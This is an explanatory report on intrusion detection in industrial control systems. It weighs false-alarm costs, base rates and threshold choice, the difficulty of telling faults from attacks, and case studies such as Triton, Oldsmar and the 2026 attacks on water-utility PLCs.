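The company that managed the plant's technology said the emergency systems had worked as designed and the plant was never in danger. Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant, told Krebs that any automatic shutdown still requires the safety systems to work, and there is always a chance that one of them fails. He estimated that replacement electricity costs about $1 million a day, which would come to about $2 million for this shutdown.

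The oscillating backup system supports Weiss's point. Inspectors later recorded a violation, also dated 7 March, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hatch 2 3Q/2008 Plant Inspection Findings* (2008). The plant had failed to remove all the water from that system's lubricating oil, and the turbine controls had corroded. The inspectors rated its safety significance as very low, and their entry does not mention the shutdown.

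Security software has also stopped production. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. The company blamed a bug that let its system send bad data to millions of customers' computers, according to *CrowdStrike blames 'undetected error' for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (Associated Press, 2024).

Tesla halted some production lines in Texas and Nevada. *Tesla halted some production lines due to global IT outage* (Jin and Sriram, 2024) quotes an internal email that lists "manufacturing devices" among the affected equipment. Some factory machinery displayed error messages, and Tesla sent some night-shift workers home early, according to Business Insider's *Tesla halted some of its production lines due to the Microsoft-CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

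Neither Hatch nor Tesla stopped because a classifier mistook normal operation for an intrusion. Public examples of such a stop are hard to find. One reason may be that few plants let a classifier stop anything. Another is that, as Weiss noted, most industries don't publish their unusual events, whereas the US nuclear regulator documents all of those at nuclear plants.

### Starting again

A false alarm that stops a plant also forces it to restart, which can be more dangerous than running steadily. During a restart, temperatures, flows and levels are far from their usual values, and staff carry out steps they rarely practise. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened while workers were restarting a unit after maintenance.

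The detector is also less reliable during a restart. If its model describes steady production, its predictions get worse, and the larger residuals make another false alarm more likely. A plant that shuts down at every alarm could stop again before it reached normal operation. Engineers could build a second model for start-ups. They could also switch the detector off until the plant settles, but this would leave the plant unguarded if an attack came during that period.

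### When an attacker provokes the alarm

An attacker can also trigger false alarms so that the plant's own automatic response causes an outage. This can take much less effort than disturbing the process directly.

The tank in the first section has a CUSUM detector with δ set to 2 mm and the threshold set to 10 mm. A single reading that is wrong by 13 mm raises the total from zero to 11 mm and sets off the alarm, though 13 mm of water would do no harm. To make the tank overflow, the attacker would have to create a gap of 300 mm between the true and reported levels without anyone noticing. But if an alarm shuts off the water supply, the 13 mm error is enough to cut off the customers.

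From a total of zero, the smallest single error that provokes an alarm is just over

τ + δ

Lowering the threshold τ limits the damage from hidden attacks, but it also makes alarms easier to trigger. If a plant responds to alarms automatically, its operators therefore have to consider both effects when they set the threshold.

An attacker may be able to trigger a false alarm without controlling a sensor, because a detector that watches the network reacts to suspicious traffic, which can come from any computer that reaches the network. Learned detectors can be vulnerable too. In the benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues, altered readings made eight of the 14 detectors mistake almost all normal operation for attacks.

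All three attackers that Le and Stadler tested were trying to reach the tanks, and none tried to provoke resets. But three of the agent's six numbers count traffic to and from the office network, so an intruder who got no further than that network could still influence those three.

Repeated false alarms do more damage. If every provoked stop lasted 48 hours, as the shutdown at Hatch did, 15 of them would keep a plant out of operation for a month. The staff would probably disable the automatic response long before then, which would leave the plant with a slower defence against a real attack. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, similarly warns that attackers can use machine learning to create false alarms until operators stop taking real ones seriously.

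In at least one case, intruders triggered a plant's automatic shutdown, apparently by accident. In August 2017, they tried to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical refinery with malware called Triton. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that a check of the controllers' code failed and the safety system shut the process down. This was not a false alarm, because the intrusion was real, but the tampering alone was enough to stop production.

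The shutdown also led to an internal investigation, which found the malware. An intruder who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to avoid triggering automatic responses, but discovery matters much less to one who only wants an outage.

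## How often can a detector be wrong before acting on its alarms costs more than it saves?

The answer depends on how rare attacks are, because a detector has far more chances to be wrong about normal operation than about an attack. Suppose a plant's detector judges every minute of operation, catches 95% of attacks, and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or one false alarm per 1,000 normal minutes. Suppose also that one minute in 500,000 contains an attack, which is about one minute a year. Over the 525,600 minutes in a year, the detector raises about 526 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm has about a 1 in 527 chance of being real.

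Most people expect better odds from a detector that is right 99.9% of the time. They overlook the base rate, which is how often attacks occur among all the moments that the detector judges. Bayes' theorem takes it into account:

P(attack, given an alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied Bayes' theorem to a small office network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which contain traces of that day's two intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions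 instead of all of them reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

### When acting on an alarm pays

A plant can still benefit from acting on alarms that are mostly false, if a missed attack costs much more than a needless response. Acting pays when

p × d × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × f × (cost of a false response)

The left side is the average loss the response prevents each minute, and the right side is the average cost of needless responses. Suppose a miss costs $50 million, a needless shutdown $100,000 and a needless call to an operator $100, and that every response to a real alarm prevents the whole loss.

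| | Automatic shutdown | Call to an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one false response | $100,000 | $100 |
| False responses per year | $52.56 million | $52,560 |
| Loss prevented per year | $49.93 million | $49.93 million |
| Result per year | Loss of $2.63 million | Gain of $49.88 million |
| Break-even false alarm rate | 0.095% | 95% |

Automatic shutdown falls slightly short of breaking even, because the detector has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and misses some attacks. At that rate, even a detector that caught every attack would only break even.

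Calling an operator easily saves more than it costs in this calculation, but the break-even rate of 95% is suspiciously high. A detector that sounded at random in 95% of all minutes would be useless, yet it would also break even, because attacks cost this plant an average of $100 a minute, the same as one call. The calculation includes the cost of the operator's time but assumes that the operator has unlimited attention and always responds in time. If a tank overflows in 100 seconds and the operator needs ten minutes to respond, the call won't prevent the overflow.

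The result also depends heavily on the base rate, which a plant's owner can only guess. If attacks were ten times rarer, the break-even rate for shutdowns would fall to 0.0095%, or about 50 false alarms a year. The length of an attack matters too. If each attack lasts ten minutes, one attack minute in 500,000 means one attack every nine or ten years. The response then prevents at most about $5.3 million of losses a year, while false shutdowns still cost more than $52 million.

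### A better setting can miss more attacks

Rearranging the rule gives a simple test for any response:

d / f > ((1 − p) × cost of a false response) / (p × cost of a miss)

The left side is how many times more likely an alarm is in an attack minute than in a normal one. For the example detector, this ratio is 950. A shutdown requires a ratio of about 1,000 and a call to an operator requires about 1, so the same alarm can justify a call but not a shutdown.

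An engineer can use the right side of this test, written η, to choose the alarm threshold. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) gives a formula for a detector whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width σ, one centred on μ₀ in normal operation and one centred on μ₁ during attacks:

best threshold = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + (σ² / (μ₁ − μ₀)) × ln η

Suppose the centres are four widths apart. A threshold halfway between them would catch 98% of attacks but give about 12,000 false alarms a year, or 33 a day. With η = 1,000, the best threshold is 1.7 widths higher. It catches only 61% of attacks but gives 51 false alarms a year, and the plant gains about $27 million from automatic shutdowns. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, especially at the extremes where false alarms occur, so an engineer would have to check the false alarm rate on the plant's own data.

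Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, built a fuller version of the rule that also allows the owner to ignore an alarm, or to respond without one. If C is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false response, the expected cost, counted in false responses, is

min(C × p × (1 − d), (1 − p) × (1 − f)) + min(C × p × d, (1 − p) × f)

The first term covers moments without an alarm, and the second covers moments with one. Each term is the cost of doing nothing or the cost of responding, whichever is lower.

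They calculated the results for C = 500, which is also the ratio of $50 million to $100,000, using error rates similar to those of a detector from a 1998 US military evaluation. With these values, the detector is useful only if between about 1 in 15 million and 1 in 140 network sessions are intrusions. Below that range, the owner should ignore every alarm, and above it, the owner should treat every session as an intrusion.

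A second detector widens the range of conditions in which acting on alarms is worthwhile. The evaluation had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. At that base rate, adding an identical but independent detector and responding to an alarm from either one cut the expected cost by more than two thirds. When intrusions were rarer than about 1 in 400,000, responding only when both detectors raised an alarm was better.

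The plant in the example is in that rarer range. Two independent copies of its detector would both catch about 90% of attacks and would raise a false alarm together about once every two years. Acting only when both raise an alarm would turn the yearly loss of $2.63 million into a gain of about $47 million. This gain depends on the false alarms being independent. If both detectors read the same noisy sensor, many of their false alarms will coincide, and the second detector will add little.

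An owner who cannot estimate the cost of a missed attack can instead limit how far the detection rate may fall. *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (2026) sets a maximum drop in recall for a particular operating context, then picks the threshold with the fewest false positives within that limit. This avoids guessing at costs, but someone still has to decide how many extra missed attacks are acceptable.

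### Error rates at a real plant

The rule depends on the error rates an engineer puts into it, and these can change when a detector moves from a test to a working plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on records from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely altered both datasets with the same kinds of simulated attack and fixed the false alarm rate at 0.1%. With one decision every 30 seconds, that gives about three false alarms a day, which Blakely calls "a small enough load to argue about", compared with about 29 a day at a rate of 1%.

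In one kind of attack, which pushed a control loop towards instability, the best neural network flagged 90% of the altered samples from the simulator but only 1% of those from the real facility, so d / f in the test above fell from 900 to 10. An alarm from that network would still justify a $100 call, but not a shutdown. Simpler statistical methods did better, and the best of them flagged nearly every altered sample in seven of the nine kinds of attack at the facility. No detector caught replayed old readings at this false alarm rate.

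The two processes differ in many ways, so the drop may not be due to simulation. Blakely also set the thresholds using the detectors' training data, which could make the false alarm rates look lower than they would be on new data. The facility ran steadily for almost the whole record, so the results do not cover start-ups or shutdowns.

False alarm rates can change just as sharply between sites. In *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026) tuned a detector on a simulated group of four oil wells, and it gave 0.027 false alarms a day. When they moved it unchanged to a simulated site with a warmer climate and noisier instruments, the rate rose 20-fold to 0.55 a day. Refitting the process model to normal data from the new site brought the rate down to 0.036. An owner who used the first site's figures to calculate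 the break-even point would have got the wrong answer for the second site until someone refitted the model.

Wolsing and colleagues point out that worn components and gradual changes in operation also alter what is normal at a single plant. Engineers therefore have to remeasure the false alarm rate from time to time. They can do this without any attacks, whereas measuring the detection rate requires them.

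### Damage that grows with delay

So far we have assumed that a response prevents either the whole loss or none of it. Ulvila and Gaffney assume nearly the same thing, counting an intrusion as detected only if the defender stops it before it does damage. In a real plant, the damage often grows as long as the attack lasts. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets the attack run longer.

Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, add up both effects:

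loss = (cost per false alarm × false alarm rate × number of time steps) + (damage at each step from the start of the attack until detection)

They applied this to a day in a water network, with the damage in each hour proportional to the demand for water. When a false alarm cost 8 units, the best fixed threshold detected an attack after six hours. The worst attack did 99 units of damage, and the total loss was 181.86.

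These figures imply a false alarm in about 43% of hours, or roughly ten a day. Such a sensitive setting is best only because the formula weighs the damage from one attack against each day's false alarms. That is a reasonable worst case for an owner who expects an attack today. If the owner expects one attack a year, the damage should count only 1/365 as much, and the best threshold would be far higher.

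Deliberately delaying a response also has a cost. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. Aljumaily and colleagues tested a policy of this kind on their simulated wells. In most of their 144 combinations of costs and attack rates, the cheapest option was to wait six hours after an alarm, collect more readings and then decide, with an analyst reviewing unclear cases.

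However, their calculation left out the cost of the six hours. They found that waiting costs more than it saves once an ongoing attack does hourly damage of roughly 0.4% to 0.8% of the cost of a miss. For a $50 million miss, that is $200,000 to $400,000 an hour. A slow leak of production data might stay below that, but most attacks that move a process towards its safety limit would not.

The rule should also count only damage that the response can still prevent. In the fertilizer plant that Abbas and colleagues simulated, the boiler shut down despite a correct alarm, so the lost production should not count.

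### Costs that change, and attackers who choose their moment

The cost of each error depends on the state of the plant. Suppose a needless shutdown costs $100,000 during the day but only $20,000 at night, when full reservoirs can supply most customers. If the cost of a miss stays the same, the break-even false alarm rate at night is 0.475%, and automatic shutdown saves money with the same detector that would make it lose money during the day. A plant could use automatic shutdown at night and call an operator during the day.

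An attacker who learns of this arrangement will attack by day, when the defence is weaker. The base rate then varies with the time of day, and a yearly average understates the daytime danger. To account for this, Ghafouri and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the thresholds and starts the attack when it will cause the most damage before detection. The defender chooses thresholds with that attack in mind.

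In their water network, the best plan used a high threshold until late morning, when demand was low, and a much lower one from midday. An attack that began in the early afternoon, the worst time under this plan, did 39 units of damage, compared with 99 under the fixed threshold. False alarms and threshold changes together added about 17 units more than under the fixed threshold, so the total loss fell from 181.86 to 138.88. Each threshold change added 10 units to the loss. If each had added 45 or more, the best plan would have been to keep one threshold all day.

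The gain was smaller in a later study with more realistic data. In *A game-theoretic approach for selecting optimal time-dependent thresholds for anomaly detection* (2019), Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues used water-quality measurements and simulated contamination of different strengths. Changing the threshold over the day reduced the loss by about 16%, from 222.45 to 187.72. Over 42 separately simulated days, the average loss was within 5% of the calculated value.

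They also compared thresholds chosen for attacks alone with thresholds chosen for a mixture of attacks and random faults. The first set worked almost as well as the second against the mixture, and much better when there were only attacks. A random fault can happen at any hour, so a defender who worries about faults spreads the detector's sensitivity across the day. This leaves the most dangerous hours less protected, and an attacker can pick those hours.

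### Operators who stop trusting alarms

An operator who has checked hundreds of false alarms may check the next one slowly or not at all. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security analysts, measures this alert fatigue by the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift, and the false positive rate.

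Control room operators face an added difficulty because automation keeps the process steady most of the time, leaving them little to do until an alarm sounds and the outcome suddenly depends on them (*Managing the unexpected*, 2025).

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, and turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. In the plant example, 99.8% of alarms are false. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.00019%, or one false alarm a year. That is one five-hundredth of the break-even rate for automatic shutdowns, even though a false call costs only $100.

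Lost trust can cost far more than the needless calls. Suppose the operator responds correctly and in time to 90% of real alarms at first, but to only 30% after a year of false ones. The expected loss prevented falls from about $45 million a year to $15 million, while the needless calls cost about $53,000. An attacker can also exploit this lost trust. Axelsson cites old advice among security specialists that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

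A plant may therefore do better with a detector that catches fewer attacks but gives fewer false alarms. Suppose one detector catches 95% of attacks but gives 526 false alarms a year, and operators respond in time to 30% of its real alarms. The plant would stop about 29% of attacks. The detector with 51 false alarms a year catches only 61% of attacks, but if operators trusted it enough to respond in time to half of its real alarms, the plant would stop about 31%. These response rates are invented for illustration. To choose between the two detectors, the owner would need to measure the actual rates, for example with unannounced drills.

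## What happens when an intrusion is mistaken for a fault, or a fault for an intrusion?

An operator who believes an alarm still has to decide what caused it. If a part has failed, staff repair it and restart the plant. If an intruder caused the problem, staff should first cut the affected equipment off from the network, save the evidence and find out how far the intruder got.

If staff mistake an intrusion for a fault, they may replace a working sensor and restart the plant while the intruder is still in the control system and able to attack again. If they mistake a fault for an intrusion, isolating the plant can interrupt production, and the worn part stays in place while they search for an intruder who doesn't exist.

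### Why the readings look alike

Suppose the water tank's sensor reports a steady 0.6 m while the real level rises. The sensor may have jammed, or an attacker may be forging its readings. The residual is the same either way, and adding up residuals with CUSUM does not reveal their source. Actuators pose the same problem, because a stuck valve and a hijacked one both fail to follow the PLC's command. Settings were altered in the July 2026 attacks on water systems, but a typing mistake can also change settings.

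The pattern of errors in the readings gives some clues about whether the cause is a fault or an intrusion. A worn sensor often drifts slowly and alone, while an attack may change several readings at once. But one failed pump can also disturb several readings, and an attacker can imitate slow drift.

Protective devices don't always show whether the cause is a fault or an attack. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) that a short circuit between two lines of a solar array in weak sunlight may draw too little current to blow the fuse. The only sign of the fault may then be odd measurements, which an attacker could also produce by forging data.

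### Network data alone, and with physical data added

In *Assessment of Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection and Classification for Industrial Control Systems*, Müller, Ziras and Heussen (2022) tested whether classifiers separate attacks from faults better when given process readings as well as network traffic. The data came from a water distribution testbed in which four PLCs move water among eight tanks in a repeating cycle.

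The recording contains 20 attacks and nine faults. In eight of the attacks, the attacker intercepted messages between two devices (a man-in-the-middle attack). Five were denial-of-service attacks, which overload a device with traffic, and seven were network scans. Three of the faults were water leaks, and six were breakdowns of sensors or pumps. The researchers summarised each second's network traffic, about 2,600 packets on average, and combined the summary with that second's pressures, flows, and pump and valve states.

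The test used the last two events of each class, which were kept out of the training data. Several earlier studies had put different seconds of the same event in both the training and test data, which makes a classifier look better than it is.

The table gives F1-scores, for which 1 is perfect. The average covers normal operation, the three kinds of attack, and faults.

| Classifier | Average, network only | Average, with physical data | Faults, network only | Faults, with physical data |
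|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Support vector machine | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Neural network | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Physical data raised the average score by 15.5 percentage points across the four classifiers. With network data alone, they could barely recognise a fault, since a leaking pipe hardly changes the traffic. Physical data also helped them recognise scans, which don't affect the physical process. If two attacks look similar on the network but only one disturbs the water, normal readings help identify the other.

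The support vector machine, which separates classes by drawing boundaries between them, did best. With the three kinds of attack combined, it labelled the seconds of the test as follows:

| True state | Labelled normal | Labelled attack | Labelled fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,460 | 45 | 41 |
| Attack | 14 | 172 | 0 |
| Fault | 48 | 1 | 74 |

The detector never labelled an attack as a fault, and it labelled only one second of a fault as an attack. In most of its errors, it confused normal operation with a fault or an attack. It missed 39% of the fault seconds and raised false alarms in 5.6% of the normal ones. At one judgement a second, that false-alarm rate would give a plant about 4,800 false alarms a day, so staff would spend far more time on false alarms than on deciding whether an alarm came from a fault or an attack.

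Many of these errors lasted only a second, so Müller and colleagues tried a filter that outputs the most frequent of the last six labels. On part of the test data, it raised the average score from 0.88 to 0.91 and greatly reduced false alarms, but it also increased the average detection delay from 0.75 to 3 seconds. Without the filter, the classifier recognised every kind of attack immediately and faults after 3 seconds. With it, faults took 6 seconds, and both denial-of-service and man-in-the-middle attacks took 3, which is acceptable for the water tank but too slow for a substation.

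The classifier almost never confused attacks with faults, which is encouraging, but all 123 seconds of fault data came from two events. The classifier had also trained on the same kinds of attacks, and none of the attackers tried to imitate a fault. Müller and colleagues add that larger power systems have more components and depend on weather and customers, which makes their normal behaviour harder to learn.

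### Comparing copies of the same reading

Such classifiers need recorded attacks for training, which few plants have. Ahsan and colleagues propose a method that looks for the point where a value changed. They designed it for the software that coordinates solar panels, batteries and other small energy sources for a utility.

A reading in such a system exists in at least three places: the measuring device, the network message and the log of the management program. The analyst first compares these copies with each other and with a record of normal values, then follows the reading through the program's calculations to the command the program sends back to the equipment.

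In one of the team's cases, all three copies showed the same abnormal value, about 1.97 million, and the program processed it as expected. The method labelled this a fault. In another case, the device had measured about 1.16 million, but the message and the log both showed 1.43 million, so someone had evidently changed the value on its way to the program. In a third, the three copies agreed and looked normal, but a later number in the program did not follow from them, which pointed to an attack on the computer's memory.

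The method can give a better explanation for its answer than a classifier that outputs only a label. It needs the program's source code and detailed logs, though not a large set of recorded attacks, and an analyst still has to do part of the work. The evidence is five cases that the researchers constructed, so there is no error rate to compare with the 2022 study.

The fifth case was designed to defeat the method. A real fault produced the abnormal value of 1.97 million, and an attacker lowered the number in the network message by about 4%. Because the copies no longer matched, the method classified the event as data falsification and missed the fault. The attacker was real, but staff who acted on this label would have left the broken equipment unrepaired. The opposite mistake is also possible. If an attacker forged the value at the sensor, all the copies would match, and the forgery would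 look like a fault.

According to Ahsan and colleagues, analyst teams in the energy industry already combine physical and computer evidence by hand, which takes a lot of time. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has built a step-by-step application to guide plant staff through this work and help them decide whether an anomaly suggests malicious activity or a maintenance problem (Honas, 2024, *Operational Process for Trigger Identification and Comprehension (OPTIC)*).

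### Triton: a restart with the intruders still inside

Intruders caused two shutdowns at a Saudi refinery in 2017. Engineers attributed the first, in June, to a mechanical fault. The second, in August, led investigators to the Triton malware.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public reports. The intruders were in the refinery's office network by May 2017. On 2 June, their malware accidentally shut down one controller of the safety instrumented system, which halted the refinery. According to Dark Reading's report on a later US indictment, the safety controls had detected the malicious code and started the shutdown within minutes. The safety system had therefore reacted to the intrusion, but staff can't identify the cause from a shutdown alone.

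Accounts differ on who chose the label. Idaho National Laboratory attributes it in one place to the refinery's engineers and in another to engineers from Schneider Electric, which made the controllers. Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the August attack, blamed Schneider in a talk covered by Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). He said the company had collected logs from the machine, studied them in its laboratory and addressed what it thought was a mechanical problem.

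Schneider replied that it had not been on site. It said the refinery had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, which found no fault in the components and returned them. Cutting the processors' power had erased their memory, so nobody could tell whether an intrusion had caused the failure. If this account is right, the tests ruled out the refinery's explanation, and cutting the power had already destroyed evidence of an intrusion.

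The refinery restarted after a week. The intruders kept their access for two more months and ran their programs several times. On 4 August, six safety controllers shut the plant down. E&E News reports that the control room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the refinery suspected an intrusion and called in Schneider, whose local engineer responded within four hours. It then hired the security company FireEye to lead the investigation.

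According to Idaho National Laboratory, the plant was shut down for 10 days and lost about $938,000 in revenue. It suffered no physical damage, though Gutmanis said the attack could at worst have released toxic hydrogen sulphide. The laboratory says the attack was not fully understood until November, when the security company Dragos published its analysis. US prosecutors later attributed two emergency shutdowns to the same campaign, according to a Justice Department announcement reproduced by CSIAC, a US defence information centre.

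Blaming the equipment in June was a reasonable first guess, because parts fail far more often than intruders reach a safety system. If one unexplained safety shutdown in 200 came from an attack, an engineer who always blamed equipment would be right 99.5% of the time. Another day offline for an investigation would cost about $94,000, based on the refinery's August losses. Even if that day were certain to expose any intruder, the investigation would save money on average only if an undiscovered attack cost more than 200 × $94,000, or about $19 million.

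A clue from the network can change this result. Gutmanis said that the refinery's antivirus software had flagged traffic from a password-stealing tool. If such a warning is 50 times as likely during an attack as at other times, it raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 5. The extra day is then worth its cost if an undiscovered attack costs more than about $470,000, half of what the August shutdown cost. These odds are invented, but the laboratory's review found 14 signs in the 90 days before that shutdown, each of which staff had a good chance of noticing.

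### The Illinois pump: a fault labelled a foreign hack

In November 2011, a water pump failed at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District in Illinois. The district called in a computer repairman, who checked the control system's records and found a five-month-old login from a Russian internet address under the username of a contractor, Jim Mimlitz (Zetter, 2011, *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*).

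The district told the Environmental Protection Agency, and the information reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, where state police work with federal agencies. On 10 November, the centre issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It alleged that an intruder in Russia had made the control system switch on and off until the pump burned out. Zetter could not establish whether the repairman or the centre first concluded there had been a hack. The state police and the Department of Homeland Security each blamed the other for the report.

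Joe Weiss, the consultant who commented on the Hatch shutdown, wrote about the report and gave details to journalists. News stories described the incident as possibly the first successful cyberattack on US infrastructure.

The federal response team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, learned of the report on 16 November. It could not confirm an intrusion from the log file, so at the district's request it sent a team, which worked with the FBI to interview staff and inspect the equipment. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published on 23 November, stated that neither agency had found evidence of an intrusion or of malicious or unauthorised traffic from Russia. The pump failure had not affected customers.

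Mimlitz had logged in while on holiday in Russia because the district had phoned to ask for help with some data. He told the Associated Press (2011) that "a quick and simple phone call to me right away" would have settled the matter. Remote logins by contractors are ordinary at water utilities. Many utilities have small staffs and rely on remote connections so that a vendor can diagnose equipment without visiting the site (Fortune, 2026).

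The intelligence centre had also treated earlier glitches in the remote access system as signs of the intrusion. Mimlitz blamed the glitches on another contractor's changes, and said the logs indicated an electrical or mechanical failure of the pump. ICS-CERT was still analysing the cause of the pump failure when it published its correction. The mistaken label led to a federal investigation and public alarm, but none of these accounts describes anyone shutting down or isolating the water system because of it.

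### Oldsmar: an attack that investigators could not confirm

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that a remote user had raised the dose of sodium hydroxide, or lye, which controls the water's acidity. The setting went from 100 to 11,000 parts per million, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*. The operator immediately changed it back, which was the right first step whether the cause was an intruder or a keyboard error. According to PBS, the sheriff said the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply, and that a second chemical check would have caught it.

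Local police labeled the incident an intrusion. Three days after it happened, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021) announced an unlawful intrusion of three to five minutes. The Tampa Bay Times (2023) reported that Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, later said detectives had learned that the plant had remote access for a consultant and assumed someone had used it to attack.

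Federal agencies accepted that the change at Oldsmar was an intrusion. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021), a joint advisory dated 11 February, attributed it to "unidentified cyber actors". According to a Massachusetts *Notice to Public Water Suppliers*, the Environmental Protection Agency recommended that all water systems apply a list of protective measures where applicable. Officials later cited Oldsmar in support of a $1 billion grant programme and when announcing new security rules for the water sector in 2023.

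The information-sharing centre WaterISAC, quoted by CyberScoop, had early on raised the alternative possibility that someone with permission meant to enter 110 or 111 and failed to delete the trailing zeros.

In April 2023, the FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the Oldsmar incident. Braithwaite called the incident a "non-event" and said the FBI thought the operator who reported the change had probably made it by accident. The FBI did not say this in its statement, and the sheriff's office told the Tampa Bay Times that its case was still open, so neither an attack nor a mistake has been confirmed.

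The advisory was only partly updated as the evidence changed. A later copy from CISA includes the FBI's statement but still begins with the claim that unidentified actors gained unauthorised access and raised the dose.

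## What harm have cyberattacks on control systems done to the public?

In late July 2026, intruders locked operators out of the equipment that runs water systems in several US states. Some utilities lost pressure, and some towns told residents to boil their water, but there is no evidence that the attacks made the water dangerous. Other attacks have cut off electricity for hours, heating for two days and fuel deliveries for most of a week. The harm depends on how long a disruption lasts, how much water, heat or fuel is stored, which other services need it, and whether staff can run the plant by hand.

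### Operators locked out of their pumps

Vicens (2026) reported in *Minnesota IT officials disclose 'coordinated cyberattack'* that a coordinated cyberattack targeted more than 30 community water systems in the state on 26 and 27 July. Michigan then reported attacks on nine of its systems, though an official said all of them were operating safely (AP, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, 2026).

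The intruders reached PLCs that were directly connected to the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses. Operators could then no longer monitor or control the equipment. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, and the effects included flooding and loss of pressure, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public warning dated 30 July.

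The same lockout had different results depending on what the PLC did. If a PLC only reports the level of a tank, losing it leaves the operator without a reading while the water keeps flowing. If the PLC controls a pump, the pump may stop, or keep running after the tank is full. The FBI and EPA also found that the harm depended on the model of PLC and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

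Loss of pressure is a health risk even if nobody has tampered with the water, because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes through cracks that water normally leaks out of. A utility that has lost pressure may therefore tell customers to boil their water until tests show that it is clean. Tests for bacteria take about a day, so the warning can last much longer than the loss of pressure.

Some towns, including Braham in Minnesota, had to use backup supplies or issue boil-water advisories while they looked for the cause, according to NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026). In an alert on 30 July, CISA (2026) also reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". On 28 July, Minnesota's IT agency had said it knew of no city currently asking residents to change how they used their water. The agency spoke only about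 Minnesota and only about requests in force that day, so both statements can be true.

NPR found no evidence that the attacks had a dangerous effect on the water supply, though the outages caused uncertainty and disruption in the towns. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a utility that has lost its monitoring equipment has fewer measurements from the hours when contamination was most likely, and a few cases of stomach illness in a small town could go unnoticed.

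The number of utilities affected is uncertain. CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector that attackers had targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). NPR later reported hundreds of compromised water facilities. The higher number may reflect evidence that emerged in the autumn or a different way of counting, since one utility can have many exposed devices.

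### Why the disruption stayed local

Water systems in the United States are generally not connected to one another, so a disruption stays within one community, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). Local electricity networks, however, draw on a shared transmission grid, and an attack on that grid could affect several states.

The number of people at risk from an attack on a water system depends mostly on the system's size. The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, which serve more than 324 million people. About 81% of the systems are small, with at most 3,300 customers each. Together they serve 7% of those people, an average of about 570 per system. Fewer than 10% of systems serve 10,000 people or more, but they supply 84% of customers, an average of at least 55,000 people per system.

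An attack on 30 average small systems would therefore reach about 17,000 people, and an attack on 30 average large ones more than 1.6 million. The Minnesota attack hit both kinds. Braham has fewer than 2,000 residents, and AP's *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026) lists Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000, among the targets.

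Large utilities can be insecure even though they have more money for security specialists and new equipment. In 2024, the EPA's inspector general assessed 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them. Those 97 systems serve about 26.6 million people, more than the roughly 40,000 small systems serve combined.

### How reserves and manual work limit the harm

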